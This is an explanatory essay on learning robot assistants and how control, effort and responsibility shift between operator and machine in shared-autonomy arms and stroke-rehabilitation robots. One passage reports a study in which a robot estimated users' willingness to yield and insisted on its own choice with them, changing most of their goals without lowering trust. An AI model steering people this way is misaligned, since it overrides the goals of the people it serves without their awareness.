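# Adaptive AI assistants and the human operator's control and responsibility

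## What it means for control to shift to a learning assistant

An adaptive AI assistant changes its behaviour using data from its own use. It may be a robot arm, an exoskeleton, a car or a computer program, and it shares a task with a person, the operator. For example, an operator who wants to open the fridge uses a joystick to steer a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. The first few times, the operator has to guide the arm through reaching, gripping the handle and pulling, and the arm's software records each attempt. After several weeks, the software can recognise the movement from one push of the joystick toward the fridge, and the arm does most of the rest. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses this scenario to explain a learning algorithm of the same name, which is short for "shared autonomy across repeated interaction".

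The operator opens the fridge with less work, as intended. But they now steer for only part of the movement and have less reason to watch the gripper, and if it pulls a jar off the shelf, others will still ask them for an explanation. There is no single answer to whether control passes to the machine as it learns and, if so, whether responsibility passes with it, because people use both words to mean several things, and one can shift without the others.

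### How two commands become one movement

Robotics researchers speak of shared control, or shared autonomy, when the operator's commands and the machine's commands jointly determine what happens. In a common version the software mixes the two at every instant:

a = β · a_machine + (1 − β) · a_human

Here a_human is the velocity the operator commands with the joystick, a_machine is the velocity the software generates, and a is the velocity the arm receives. The arbitration weight β is the machine's share, from 0 (operator only) to 1 (machine only). Suppose the operator reaches for a cup on the left at 5 cm per second, but the software has adapted to weeks of the operator opening the fridge and generates a velocity of 5 cm per second to the right. The arm moves left at 3 cm per second if β is 0.2 and right at 3 cm per second if β is 0.8, although the joystick input is the same in both cases.

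Many authors write α for the machine's share of control, but *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015), on a robot arm steered by brain signals, uses α for the user's share, so α = 1 means full human control.

Designers usually tie β to a confidence score, which measures how well the operator's movements fit some goal. In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) used a simple score, max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted target and D is the distance at which confidence falls to zero. They compared a "timid" rule, under which the machine's share of control grows with confidence up to a ceiling, with an "aggressive" rule, under which the machine takes over the arm as soon as confidence passes a threshold. Their eight participants did better with the timid rule when the machine had the wrong target. When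 the machine had the right target and the task was easy, participants were divided over which rule they preferred. Some chose the timid rule, though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

A later confidence score, from *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), also takes account of the operator's current command. It is 0.3 times the agreement between the operator's and the machine's commands, plus 0.7 times e^(−d). Agreement runs from 1 (a full push in the machine's direction) to −1 (a full push against it). At d = 0.1, confidence is about 0.93 with full agreement and about 0.33 with full resistance, so resistance alone lowers the machine's share. Belsare and colleagues capped that share at 0.8 so that the operator always keeps some influence. If the operator lets go of the joystick, the machine controls the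 movement.

Jonnavittula and colleagues work out what such a ceiling costs. Let g be a goal the arm has learned and g* the new goal the operator now wants. If each command points at its own goal and grows with the distance s still has to travel, where s is the arm's position, the arm comes to rest where the two cancel:

β(g − s) + (1 − β)(g* − s) = 0, so s = βg + (1 − β)g*

The arm can then miss the new goal by up to β times the distance between the goals. If the cup is 50 cm from the fridge handle and β is at its ceiling of 0.8, the arm can stall 40 cm short of the cup. A lower ceiling reduces the error, but the operator has to steer more. In simulation, the error stayed below this bound. It is worst when the new goal is close to an old one, because the operator's movements then resemble ones the software has already learned.

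More recent systems give the operator more ways to regain influence. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), the operator's share of control rises when the operator's and machine's commands diverge, when the machine's uncertainty is high, and when the operator pushes hard. The system computes separate weights for horizontal movement, height and rotation, so the machine can control one while the operator controls another.

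Blending is also just one of several designs. In *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) list it alongside fixed allocation, switching between modes, and parallel schemes in which, for example, the person positions the gripper while the machine turns it. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues reviewed 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024 and counted 32 that blend inputs. A single β is at best a loose description of control in the rest.

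### Learning is different from switching

An assistant learns if its response to the same situation and the same joystick push changes because of what happened in earlier uses. In the study by Belsare and colleagues, β went up and down many times within a single reach, but the assistant learned nothing about its user, since the formula was the same for the eighteenth participant as for the first.

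The assistant may learn about the task. Jonnavittula and colleagues train their software to reproduce the operator's past joystick commands. A second component learns to distinguish recorded behaviour from artificially distorted copies, and its output sets β. After each use, the system adds the new recording to its data and retrains. The same push toward the fridge can produce a β near 0 in the first week and near 1 a few weeks later.

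An assistant can also learn what a particular operator wants. In *Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) noticed that some people steer straight at an object while others move along one axis at a time, and that some go over obstacles while others go around. They propose modelling each person as minimising a weighted sum of path features, and updating the weights with every new path. An assistant can learn new goals too. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) describes a robot that gives the operator more authority when no known goal explains the input, and then learns the missing goal from demonstrations.

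Finally, an assistant can learn how the operator reacts to it. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) gives each operator an "adaptability" between 0 and 1, the probability that the person switches to the robot's goal when the two disagree. The software raises its estimate when the person goes along and lowers it when the person insists. This kind of learning arguably bears most directly on control, because it helps the machine reach a goal other than the one the operator asked for, whereas learning how the fridge opens helps it carry out the operator's request.

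Designers can also let the software learn the weight β. In *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy* (2019), the system computes, after the fact, which weight would have been best at each moment and trains a neural network to predict that weight.

The assistant learns from behaviour that its own help has shaped. Dragan and Srinivasa warn that aggressive help toward a wrong goal corrupts the training data, since the recorded path then contains the user's struggle against the robot. *SARI* avoids a related problem by inferring the task from the operator's joystick commands and leaving out the machine's contribution. If the software treated the arm's own motion as a sign of the operator's intention, any assistance toward the fridge would count as evidence that the operator wanted to reach the fridge.

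Much of the older literature on "adaptive automation" is about systems that move a task between person and machine by a fixed rule, rather than systems that learn. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) offer a framework that separates what such a system changes from what triggers the change. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists the triggers: critical events, the operator's performance, physiological signals, models of the operator's thinking, and mixtures of these. Johnson (2025) reserves "adaptive" for systems that shift control automatically and uses "adaptable" for those in which the human starts the change. An autopilot that takes over whenever the pilot's heart rate passes a limit is adaptive in Johnson's sense, even if the limit never changes and the autopilot responds the same way on every flight.

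A study that compares low, medium and high assistance shows how people behave at each level, but not how they behave when the level rises gradually over weeks in response to their own actions, perhaps without their noticing. The usual design also makes this harder to detect. Dragan and Srinivasa, for example, balanced the order of conditions across participants and treated practice during the session as an effect to correct for. This is a sound way to compare two fixed rules, but it removes the trend over time that researchers studying a learning assistant would be looking for.

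### Five meanings of control and responsibility

In the fridge example, "who is in control?" could mean five different things. The answers below assume that the arm has learned the task well and that both commands are equally strong.

| Question | First week | Some weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the effort? | The operator, throughout | Mostly the machine, after one push |
| Whose command prevails in a conflict? | The operator's, with β near 0 | The machine's, whenever β is above 0.5 |
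| Whose goal does the arm reach? | The operator's | The operator's, as long as they want the fridge |
| Who feels in charge? | Probably the operator | Nobody knows without asking |
| Who has to answer for a broken jar? | The operator | Very likely still the operator |

Each row has its own literature. Rehabilitation researchers study effort, particularly slacking, the motor system's tendency to reduce its own output when a machine will do the work. Psychologists study the sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling an event. Philosophers and lawyers debate a claimed responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine did. Formulas for measuring a shift in control mostly cover one row at a time.

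The rows do not move together, so a larger machine share does not necessarily mean less human effort, less felt control or less blame. In one task, Belsare and colleagues asked 18 users to grasp an object standing behind and between two others. One version of the assistant included only the front two among its possible goals. It always assigned high confidence to a wrong goal, so its share of control stayed high and the users had to work against it. They gave significantly more joystick input than with a version that included all three objects.

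The operator's effort can also change while the rule for sharing control stays the same. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) used the same controller throughout and varied only whether 25 participants could see or hear which object the robot had inferred was the target. With that information, participants made fewer corrections, and the inferred target matched the intended one more often.

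A learning assistant can change an operator's goal without clearly reducing the operator's trust in it. Nikolaidis and colleagues asked participants which of two bottles a robot arm should clear from a table first, then set up the robot to treat the other bottle as the better choice. In one group, the robot estimated each person's adaptability and insisted on its own choice with those who seemed likely to yield. By the last trial, 9 of 16 people in this group were steering toward the robot's bottle. In a group whose robot followed the user's preference, 2 of 17 changed bottles. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, although with so few people a moderate difference could have gone undetected. In both groups, the joystick only informed the software, which issued every movement, so measuring the share of commands issued by the human and the machine would not have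 shown this change.

Accountability is the aspect of control most likely to stay with the operator when others shift to the assistant. Farhadi and colleagues recommend that the human lead the team by setting objectives and monitoring instead of giving continuous low-level commands, and they expect this to preserve both accountability and the sense of agency. The human may well remain accountable, at least formally. But a leader who only monitors has handed over most of the effort and much of the moment-to-moment command, and experiments are needed to show whether such a person still feels in charge or could step in competently. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person's role helps determine both what they are accountable for and what they can observe. A problem arises when a learning assistant reduces what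 the operator can see without reducing what they are accountable for.

### Who has studied it, and for how long

Shared control in robotics goes back to the early 1970s, when engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built systems that inferred an operator's task from their inputs and adjusted the commands to fit it. Assistive robots are now its largest application, accounting for 49 of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed. Human-factors researchers in aviation and defence developed the research on rules for switching control. Brain-computer interfaces and rehabilitation robots have their own research traditions. More recently, researchers on software agents have met the same problem in personal assistants that read a user's email, learn their preferences and must decide which appointments they can move without asking.

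Some of this work treats both sides as learners. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, selected 77 reports, most on two-way adaptation and more than half only a few years old. They found that researchers use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" inconsistently, which makes results hard to compare. They left out studies centred on motor adaptation, so their count probably misses part of the rehabilitation work.

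Few studies let the assistant learn and also follow the operator for long enough to see how that learning affects them. Most of the experiments that Hagenow and colleagues surveyed lasted less than an hour. Forty-one of the papers had fewer than two participants, which usually meant no formal user study, and the median among the others was ten. Mirsky and colleagues ask for measurements of change in both the person and the assistant, including whether the person's knowledge and skill outlast the assisted sessions, because someone who succeeds at the task may still depend on the assistant. Hagenow and colleagues describe an effect that a one-hour session could not detect. If a robot is very good at making coffee but terrible at making tea, its owner may gradually settle for coffee.

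## Rehabilitation robots that learn a patient's weakness

Stroke rehabilitation provides some of the clearest evidence on how people respond to an assistant that learns during use. A therapy robot holds the patient's limb, so engineers can measure the machine's contribution in newtons. Some of these robots update a model of the patient from moment to moment. The changes happen over minutes rather than weeks, but they come from the robot's learning and not from a comparison of fixed levels of help.

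### Why a soft robot has to learn the missing force

Early therapy robots often moved the arm stiffly along a set path. A stiff robot can complete the movement while the patient does nothing, and it prevents the small errors that the motor system learns from. Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008) wanted a robot that gives way when the patient pushes. In *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, they used Pneu-WREX, an air-powered exoskeleton that supports its own weight and can push on the arm with about 40 newtons.

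A soft robot lets a weak arm sag. *Real-Time Computer Modeling of Weakness Following Stroke Optimizes Robotic Assistance* (Wolbrecht, Chan and Le, 2007) illustrates this with a calculation. An average arm weighs about 25 newtons. If the robot behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 70 newtons per metre, which is at the low end for a therapist's arms, a limp arm will sag by 25/70, or about 0.36 metres. To stay soft and still reach the target, the robot needs an advance estimate of how much force to add.

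The controller therefore adds a learned force to a weak, damped spring. It stores this force as a map of the space in front of the patient, a grid of 8 × 5 × 3 points 10 cm apart, with a force value for each of three directions at every point. These 360 values represent the force the patient fails to supply at each position. The learned force should stay near zero for someone who can lift the arm unaided and grow to match the arm's full weight for someone who is paralysed.

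The software fills in the map using only the tracking error, the gap between the patient's hand and a target moving on a screen. It cannot distinguish a patient who is unable to lift from one who isn't trying. For a hand at rest and the vertical direction only, the learning rule reduces to

dF/dt = γ · e − F/τ

Here F is the learned upward force, e is how far the hand hangs below the target, γ is a learning rate and τ is a time constant. The first term, which is part of any standard adaptive controller, reduces error by increasing the force while the hand is too low. Wolbrecht and colleagues added the second term, which makes the force decay in proportion to its size. They call 1/τ the forgetting rate. At a rate of 0.1 per second, and with no error, the force would halve in about seven seconds. A rate of 0 would leave only the standard controller.

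Without decay, the force stops changing as soon as the error reaches zero, whether the robot is then carrying the whole arm or none of it. If the patient eases off, the hand sinks and the robot adds force, which it removes only if the hand rises above the target. With decay, the force F can hold steady only when the error e equals F/(γτ). The more the robot carries, the further the hand hangs below the target, and a patient who lifts it back to the target takes over some of the load.

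### The robot took over the lifting

Wolbrecht and colleagues tested forgetting rates of 0 and 0.1 with 11 people who had had a stroke at least six months earlier. They had chosen 0.1 in pilot trials with people who stayed passive. In those trials, they raised the rate until the robot could no longer bring the arm into a target 2.5 cm wide, then kept a value at which it still could. So even with forgetting, the robot could move a completely limp arm to the target.

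In the first experiment, patients followed a cursor to seven targets in an area 55 cm wide and 13 cm high. Without assistance, the task was so hard that the researchers asked for only one attempt at each target. With assistance, all 11 patients reached every target, and the robot used less force with the forgetting term than without it.

The second experiment measured more closely how the patient and robot divided the work. Patients tracked a cursor back and forth 20 times between two targets 30 cm apart at chest height. In one version, they relaxed the arm for the first five rounds, so that the robot learned to carry it, and then began to take part. With forgetting, the robot then reduced its force, especially for patients with milder impairments. Without forgetting, the force stayed high regardless of the patient's ability.

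In the other version, patients were active from the start and the robot's learned force began at zero. Without forgetting, the force gradually rose, and by the last two rounds the robot was supporting nearly 100% of the arm's weight in both mildly and severely impaired patients. With forgetting, the force settled at a level that increased linearly with the severity of the impairment. The tracking error was larger with forgetting but stayed under 2 cm.

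The 2007 paper describes a similar test with nine stroke patients and three unimpaired adults, who carried an extra load of 8.9 newtons to make the task tiring. Participants contributed significantly more force when the controller included forgetting, and errors stayed under 1.5 cm. The two papers probably share patients, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

The researchers inferred the patients' effort from the robot's force, which is reasonable for slow movements because the upward forces from robot and patient must add up to roughly the arm's weight. If the robot supplies all of that force, the patient is supplying almost none. Some of these patients could lift much of the arm's weight themselves, and their instructions were to track the target actively.

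*Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* (Reinkensmeyer, 2026) describes slacking as a slow, automatic response to small movement errors. Even a robot that doesn't learn can cause it. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) cites a study in which people with incomplete spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy when walking in a stiff gait robot than when therapists helped them by hand. That robot gave the same firm guidance throughout. The active version of the Pneu-WREX test is much better evidence about learning assistants, because the learned help started at zero and grew only as the robot corrected errors that the patients had left to it.

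Patients also told the researchers that they "felt in control", which Wolbrecht and colleagues attribute to the robot's softness. They mention this only in passing and did not measure it. If patients also felt this way in the trials without forgetting, they felt in control of movements in which the robot did nearly all the lifting.

### The robot has to forget faster than the person

In *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007) offer two matching equations to explain why a person's effort would keep falling when the robot's does not. They studied ten healthy people on a treadmill. A robot attached to the left lower leg pushed it upward whenever it swung forward, with a peak force of about 6% of body weight. This "virtual impairment" made people step too high until they learned to press down against it.

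Their model of the person is

u(i+1) = f_H · u(i) − g_H · e(i)

where u(i) is the muscle force on step i, e(i) is the error in step height and g_H is how strongly the person corrects for that error. The forgetting factor f_H is the fraction of the last force that the person keeps when there is nothing to correct. (The scale runs opposite to that of the forgetting rate above: a factor of 1 means no forgetting.) From earlier experiments, Emken and colleagues estimated an average f_H of 0.76. At that value, a person would be using only about a quarter of the original force after five error-free steps. In this model, slacking is part of how people learn movements in general, with or without a robot.

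For the robot, they looked for the rule that minimises the squared error on the next step plus λ times the squared robot force. The solution has the same form as the human rule, with an extra term that anticipates the load:

R(i+1) = f_R · R(i) − g · e(i) + (load term)

The robot's forgetting factor is f_R = f_H/(1 + λK²), where f_H is the person's forgetting factor and K is the stiffness of the leg. If robot force is penalized, λ is positive and f_R is smaller than f_H. With the values in the paper (λ = 0.1 and K = 3.0 newtons per centimetre), f_R is 0.40. The robot would forget more slowly than the person only if a designer made λ negative, which would reward the robot for pushing.

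In each experiment, participants first adapted to the upward push without help for 100 steps. After a period without the push, it returned for 200 steps, this time with the robot helping. As a small withdrawal test, the researchers sometimes switched off all forces without warning. Someone who has learned to press down against the push then steps too low for a moment, and this after-effect shows what the person has learned to do without the machine.

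With the derived controller, early errors were much smaller than without help. Assistance fell over time but never reached zero, because the robot kept reacting to the normal variation in people's steps. The researchers then changed the controller to ignore errors within three standard deviations of each person's usual step height, on average about 4 cm either side. With this change, assistance faded to zero in all ten participants, and their after-effects did not differ significantly from those after unaided practice.

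Four of the ten also took part in a test with f_R set to 0.90, above the human average. The robot ended up cancelling 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the imposed push. At 117%, it was pulling the leg down harder than the virtual impairment was pushing it up. The after-effects disappeared, a statistically significant reduction compared with full exposure to the push.

Four people is a small sample, and the researchers used a group average for f_H instead of each person's own value. The standard deviation was 0.21, so some people probably forget about as slowly as a robot with a factor of 0.90, which might account for some of the spread between 62% and 117%. A simple explanation for the missing after-effects is that, with most of the push cancelled, people had little to learn from. The test shows that an assistant can prevent someone from acquiring a skill, but not whether drivers and others who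 hand over a task they once did alone lose the skill they already have.

### What the forgetting factors imply for the division of work

A simplified calculation, which does not appear in the paper by Emken and colleagues, shows how strongly the result depends on the two forgetting factors. Suppose the load is constant, and the person and the robot correct the same error with the same gain g. Leave out the robot's load term and count forces against the load as positive. When both have settled, neither force changes from one step to the next, so

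(1 − f_H) · u = g · e and (1 − f_R) · R = g · e

Dividing one equation by the other gives R/u = (1 − f_H)/(1 − f_R). With f_H = 0.76 and f_R = 0.90, the ratio is 0.24/0.10 = 2.4, so the robot supplies 2.4/3.4, or about 71%, of their joint effort. With f_R = 0.50, the ratio is 0.48 and the robot's share falls to about 32%.

The table adds actual forces for a load of 40 newtons, about 6% of the weight of a 70 kg person. It uses the paper's average human gain, 0.80 newtons per centimetre, for both partners. The springiness of the leg bears the rest of the load.

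| Robot's forgetting factor | Robot's share of joint effort | Person's force | Robot's force | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 0% | 21 N | 0 N | 6.3 cm |
| 0.50 | 32% | 17 N | 8 N | 5.0 cm |
| 0.90 | 71% | 9 N | 22 N | 2.8 cm |
| 1.00 | 100% | 0 N | 40 N | 0 cm |

The last row corresponds to the standard controller in the stroke experiments. If the robot forgets nothing and the person forgets anything at all, the only stable outcome is for the robot to carry the whole load, however strong the person is. This matches the finding that the robot took nearly the full weight of the arm in both mildly and severely impaired patients.

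The table's percentages are shares of the joint effort, while the 62% to 117% that Emken and colleagues measured are shares of the imposed load, so the two are not directly comparable. At f_R = 0.90, the robot in the table cancels 22 of 40 newtons, or 56% of the load. The measured values may be higher because the real controller has a load term that adds to the robot's force.

In blended control, the designer usually sets the rule for β. Here the two forces add up, and nobody sets the robot's share, which results from two learning processes. Going down the table, the error and the person's force both shrink. Anyone monitoring only the error would conclude that the training was going well and miss the drop in the person's effort.

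### Slacking as the best response to a helper

In these models, slacking is closer to an efficient use of effort than to a lapse by the patient. Emken and colleagues derive the robot's rule by minimising a mixture of error and force, and they report earlier work in which a similar cost function accounts for how people adapt. If the hand reaches the target either way, using less muscle force is the better solution. In *Rehabilitation as a game*, Parodi, Viola and colleagues explicitly conclude that slacking is the human's optimal behaviour when a robot helps. They treat patient and robot as two players, each of whom weighs missing the target against their own effort, and look for the point where neither gains by changing what they do. To reduce slacking, they argue, the robot must be "lazier" than the patient, meaning that it must give more weight to its own effort than the patient does. This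 is the same condition as f_R < f_H, derived differently. In their test with a healthy person, a generous robot applied larger forces than a lazy one, and the movements were straighter.

This account seems right about the present movement, but patients are in therapy to improve later ones, and the cost function doesn't include being able to lift a cup next month. A patient may sincerely want to work hard while their motor system automatically saves effort, so it would be unfair to blame them for not trying, and telling them to try harder may not be enough. The active patients in the Pneu-WREX experiment had in fact been told to take part.

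Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer hypothesize that slacking slows recovery, but the clinical evidence is suggestive and mixed. Reinkensmeyer knows of only two trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than a comparison therapy, and he links both results to patients being passive. One used an early version of the Lokomat, a robot that moves the legs on a treadmill. *Technologies and combination therapies for enhancing movement training* describes a Lokomat trial in which 48 people with chronic stroke trained either with the robot or with a therapist's manual help. Robot training improved walking speed about half as much. Slacking may have caused the difference, or the robot's rigid guidance may have removed the variation between steps that people need for learning. The robot in this trial did not learn, so the result is weak evidence about assistants that do.

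More robotic assistance does not always lead to worse recovery. *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery*, a 2026 systematic review, includes a comparison of high and low assistance in hand training that found no significant difference, though the high-assistance group tended to recover more and feel more motivated, particularly among severely impaired patients. The review also reports that assist-as-needed training, in which the robot gives only the help the patient requires, led to significantly greater gains than constant guidance. *Impact of the robotic-assistance level on upper extremity function in stroke patients* recommends more assistance for severe impairments and less for mild ones.

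Help can also increase effort, because people give up on movements that never succeed. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer quote a stroke patient who asked, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?" Balasubramanian (2026), in *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation*, includes this effect in a causal diagram in which assistance influences motivation, motivation influences how much the patient moves, and movement influences recovery. Assistance also affects motivation by making the task less challenging, so the net effect could be positive or negative for a given patient.

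Differences between controllers are hard to detect because the benefits of robotic therapy are small. Balasubramanian cites a meta-analysis of 90 randomised trials with about 2,500 participants, which found an average gain of about 2 points on the 66-point Fugl-Meyer scale of arm impairment. Wolbrecht and colleagues did not test whether forgetting improves recovery. In their 2007 pilot, one woman trained with the forgetting controller for eight weeks and went from 27 to 30 points, but there was no comparison patient. To test this, they proposed training two groups on the same movements with different forgetting rates, so that only the patients' effort would differ.

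### How newer controllers deal with slacking

Forgetting is one of several ways to make a robot help only as needed. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer also list robots that ignore small errors and robots that wait for the patient to start moving. But if the robot waits, a patient can push just hard enough to trigger the help and then "ride" the robot for the rest of the movement.

Recent work has concentrated on a weakness of all error-based methods, which is that the error can be small whether the patient or the robot is doing the work. Kim, Moon and Choi (2026), in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy*, give their controller two gains. Gain A scales the robot's assistance, and gain B scales the effect of the patient's measured push on the movement. Every 10 milliseconds, the software sets both gains by predicting the next 20 steps and weighing tracking error, robot force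 and the patient's contribution along the path.

They first asked a healthy participant to trace a circle while contributing too little, then an appropriate amount, then too much. Average A fell from 0.68 to 0.43 and then 0.38, while the participant's share of the force rose from 10% to 88% and then 100%. In the second test, they fed an artificial force signal to three controllers and cut the simulated person's contribution to 45% for ten seconds. A purely error-based controller compensated almost at once. A controller modelled on that of Wolbrecht and colleagues let the error grow briefly, then raised its assistance. The new controller raised A and lowered B. Over the whole test, it attributed 28% of the effort to the human, compared with 60% and 54% for the other two.

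Kim and colleagues present this as a step toward preventing slacking, but the experiment shows only that the controller detects it. The simulated person pushed identically in all three cases, and the human share fell because the controller gave that push less weight. In effect, the controller responded to reduced participation by shifting more control to the robot. Because the human input was prerecorded, the experiment cannot show whether a real patient would then work harder or relax further. The controller also recalculates its gains from current measurements without learning a model of the patient, as Pneu-WREX does.

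Other designs measure signs of effort in the body. *An Assist-as-Needed Control Strategy Based on a Subjective Intention Decline Model* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) models how a patient's intention to move fades during training and adjusts assistance to prevent dependence. *A Flow-Theoretic Multimodal Control Framework Fusing Mental and Physical Engagement* (Leng, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines brain and muscle signals to distinguish patients who cannot move from those who have stopped paying attention. If the patient is focused but the muscles respond weakly, the exoskeleton adds force. If attention drifts, it guides the arm more stiffly as a penalty. The robot used 71.9% less energy while tracking stayed precise, which Leng and colleagues take as confirmation that patients contributed more. But stiff guidance is what allowed people in the gait robot to save so much energy, so the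 penalty might instead let a distracted patient rest.

Force measurements alone are not enough to determine what a patient intends, because the same torque can come from a deliberate movement, a reflex or muscles tensing against each other. *Interaction Dynamics MPC for Knee Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* (2026) describes a controller that checks whether the torque at the knee helps or opposes the planned motion and softens the robot as the patient's estimated torque grows. The paper claims only that this mechanical rule works in simulation, where the direction of the patient's torque is known.

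### When the operator wants the work done

All of this depends on effort being good for the person, which it usually is in therapy, but most people use an assistant to get something done. Reinkensmeyer mentions walking exoskeletons that measure the wearer's oxygen consumption and adjust themselves within minutes to reduce it. These machines are designed to lower human effort, which would be a fault in a therapy robot. The wheelchair user whose robot arm has learned to open the fridge would gain nothing if the arm gradually helped less, and someone whose paralysis is permanent has no strength to regain by doing more of the work.

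The mechanism may also work differently outside therapy. Pneu-WREX and its patients corrected the same visible error, because the software had set the target. With a robot arm in the kitchen, only the operator knows which cup they want, so the machine may not detect an error when it reaches for the wrong one. Pushing a joystick takes little force, so saving muscle effort probably matters less than saving time or attention. Emken and colleagues also point out that their participants adapted within a few steps while rehabilitation takes months, and they leave open whether the same equation would hold if i stood for training sessions instead of steps.

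Someone recovering from a stroke might use an arm exoskeleton for an hour of exercises in the morning and then to eat lunch. Forgetting, which gradually reduces the robot's assistance, is useful during the exercises, but at lunch it makes the spoon sag. The tracking error looks the same in both cases, so the robot cannot determine from it which kind of help the person wants, and somebody has to specify it.

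## Robot arms that learn a user's everyday tasks

In the therapy studies, the software chose the target, so it could always compute an error. When someone steers a robot arm in a kitchen, the software receives only joystick commands and has to infer the target. Many assistive arms do this by choosing from a predefined list of possible goals. SARI, the algorithm from the fridge example, instead relies on people repeating the same tasks every day, and infers what someone wants by comparing their current commands with their earlier ones.

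### How SARI takes over and hands back

A neural network called the encoder recognises the task by condensing the arm's positions and the user's commands so far into a few numbers, z. The recordings have no labels such as "fridge" or "cup", but different tasks end up with different values of z because this helps a second network, the policy, predict what the user will do next. The policy uses z and the arm's current position, s, to produce the machine's part of the blended command.

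Jonnavittula and colleagues train the two networks together. The software cuts an old recording at some moment k, gives the encoder everything before k, and compares the policy's output π with the command the user actually gave at k:

loss = ‖a_human(k) − π(s(k), z)‖²

Training reduces this loss across all the recordings. The user's own command is the only target, so if the user always steers around the fruit bowl, the arm learns to do the same. In one test, a simulated user steered for only the first half-second of each reach and the arm did the rest. The arm ended closer to the right object with a separate encoder than without one.

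The remaining part is the discriminator, the network that distinguishes real recordings from distorted copies and thereby sets β. β rises when the current input resembles the recordings and falls when it looks unfamiliar, leaving the user to steer. In the experiments, the discriminator received only the latest position and command, not the whole movement. A user reaching for a jar beside the fridge handle starts with nearly the same push as one reaching for the handle, so the discriminator can't distinguish the two at that point.

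The software could also measure uncertainty without a discriminator, by running the policy several times and returning control to the user whenever the outputs differ. Jonnavittula and colleagues compared the two methods on lifting a glass, a task the arm had encountered five times. The version without a discriminator reacted to tiny deviations and rarely helped. A rule for returning control can therefore fail either by keeping control during a new task or by returning it during a familiar one.

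### What the arm can learn from a user who has stopped steering

SARI reads only the human's commands so that the arm's own motion toward the fridge does not count as evidence that the user wants to open it. The assistance probably still influences the software's guess indirectly, because the software stores each command together with the arm's position, which the assistance has helped to determine. Once the arm has moved halfway to the fridge with this help, it is in a position the software has recorded only during fridge openings, and even a hesitant push there may resemble the commands stored from that task.

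A harder problem arises when the assistance works so well that the user lets go of the joystick, because the training target is the user's command, which is then zero. Suppose that six recordings contain a command of 5 cm per second at a point near the handle, and three later ones contain no command there because the arm was moving by itself. Unless the encoder separates the recordings without a command from the others, the output with the smallest squared error is the average, 3.3 cm per second. As more recordings without a command accumulate, the arm would slow down until the user had to push again. The effect would resemble that of the forgetting term in the therapy robots, but it would be unintended.

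Jonnavittula and colleagues did not test for this, but they acknowledge that users may stop giving commands and rely on the robot entirely. They suggest storing a recording only if the user made a correction. That would prevent the slowdown, but the software would learn nothing from an uncorrected movement, whether the user was satisfied with it or wasn't looking.

Another option is to treat silence as information. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, had a robot display the probability b it assigned to each possible goal. They model the user as someone who chooses pushes to minimise

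cost = change in distance to the goal + b · size of the push

A 1 cm push straight at the goal reduces the distance by 1 and adds b in effort. Pushing gains the user only 0.1 if the display shows a 90% probability for their goal, but 0.9 if it shows 10%, which gives them a strong reason to act. When the user does nothing, the software can therefore treat this as evidence that its leading guess is right.

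People did behave roughly this way. In an online study, 25 participants watched an arm start to move and chose whether to steer it or let it continue. Another 10 people steered a real arm with a gamepad. Both groups intervened less when they could see the probabilities. In a further study, a robot that both displayed its guess and used the new model of the user did better than robots that did only one. But not intervening implies agreement only if the user is watching and would bother to object. If a user has learned to trust the arm and looks away, the software still becomes more confident in its guess, just as it would if the user had watched and agreed.

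Two other kinds of feedback don't need continuous steering. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the robot does the task alone and learns from a person's pushes. If someone pushes down an arm that is carrying coffee too high above the table, the software gives more weight to staying low and keeps doing so after the person lets go. Pushes are imprecise, and one meant to lower the cup may also tilt it, so one version of the method updates only the feature that best matches the push. In *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025), users ranked several robot movements, such as different ways of handing over an object. Ranking needs no steering skill, but it takes time outside the task. Both methods change the person's role from steering to judging movements that the machine has produced.

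### When the user wants something new

The most direct threat to the user's control is an arm that keeps moving toward an old goal. Suppose the arm has learned to reach for the fridge handle, but the user now wants a cup at a distance d from the handle. If the arm still assigns full probability to the handle, it stops βd short of the cup, as calculated earlier. With β at 0.8 and the cup 50 cm from the handle, the arm stops 40 cm short.

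Jonnavittula and colleagues assume that the user's push is simply proportional to the distance. A frustrated user might push harder. Let e be the distance between the arm and the cup. If the user's command is k times as strong, the two commands cancel where β(d − e) = (1 − β)k · e, so the arm stops at

e = βd / (β + (1 − β)k)

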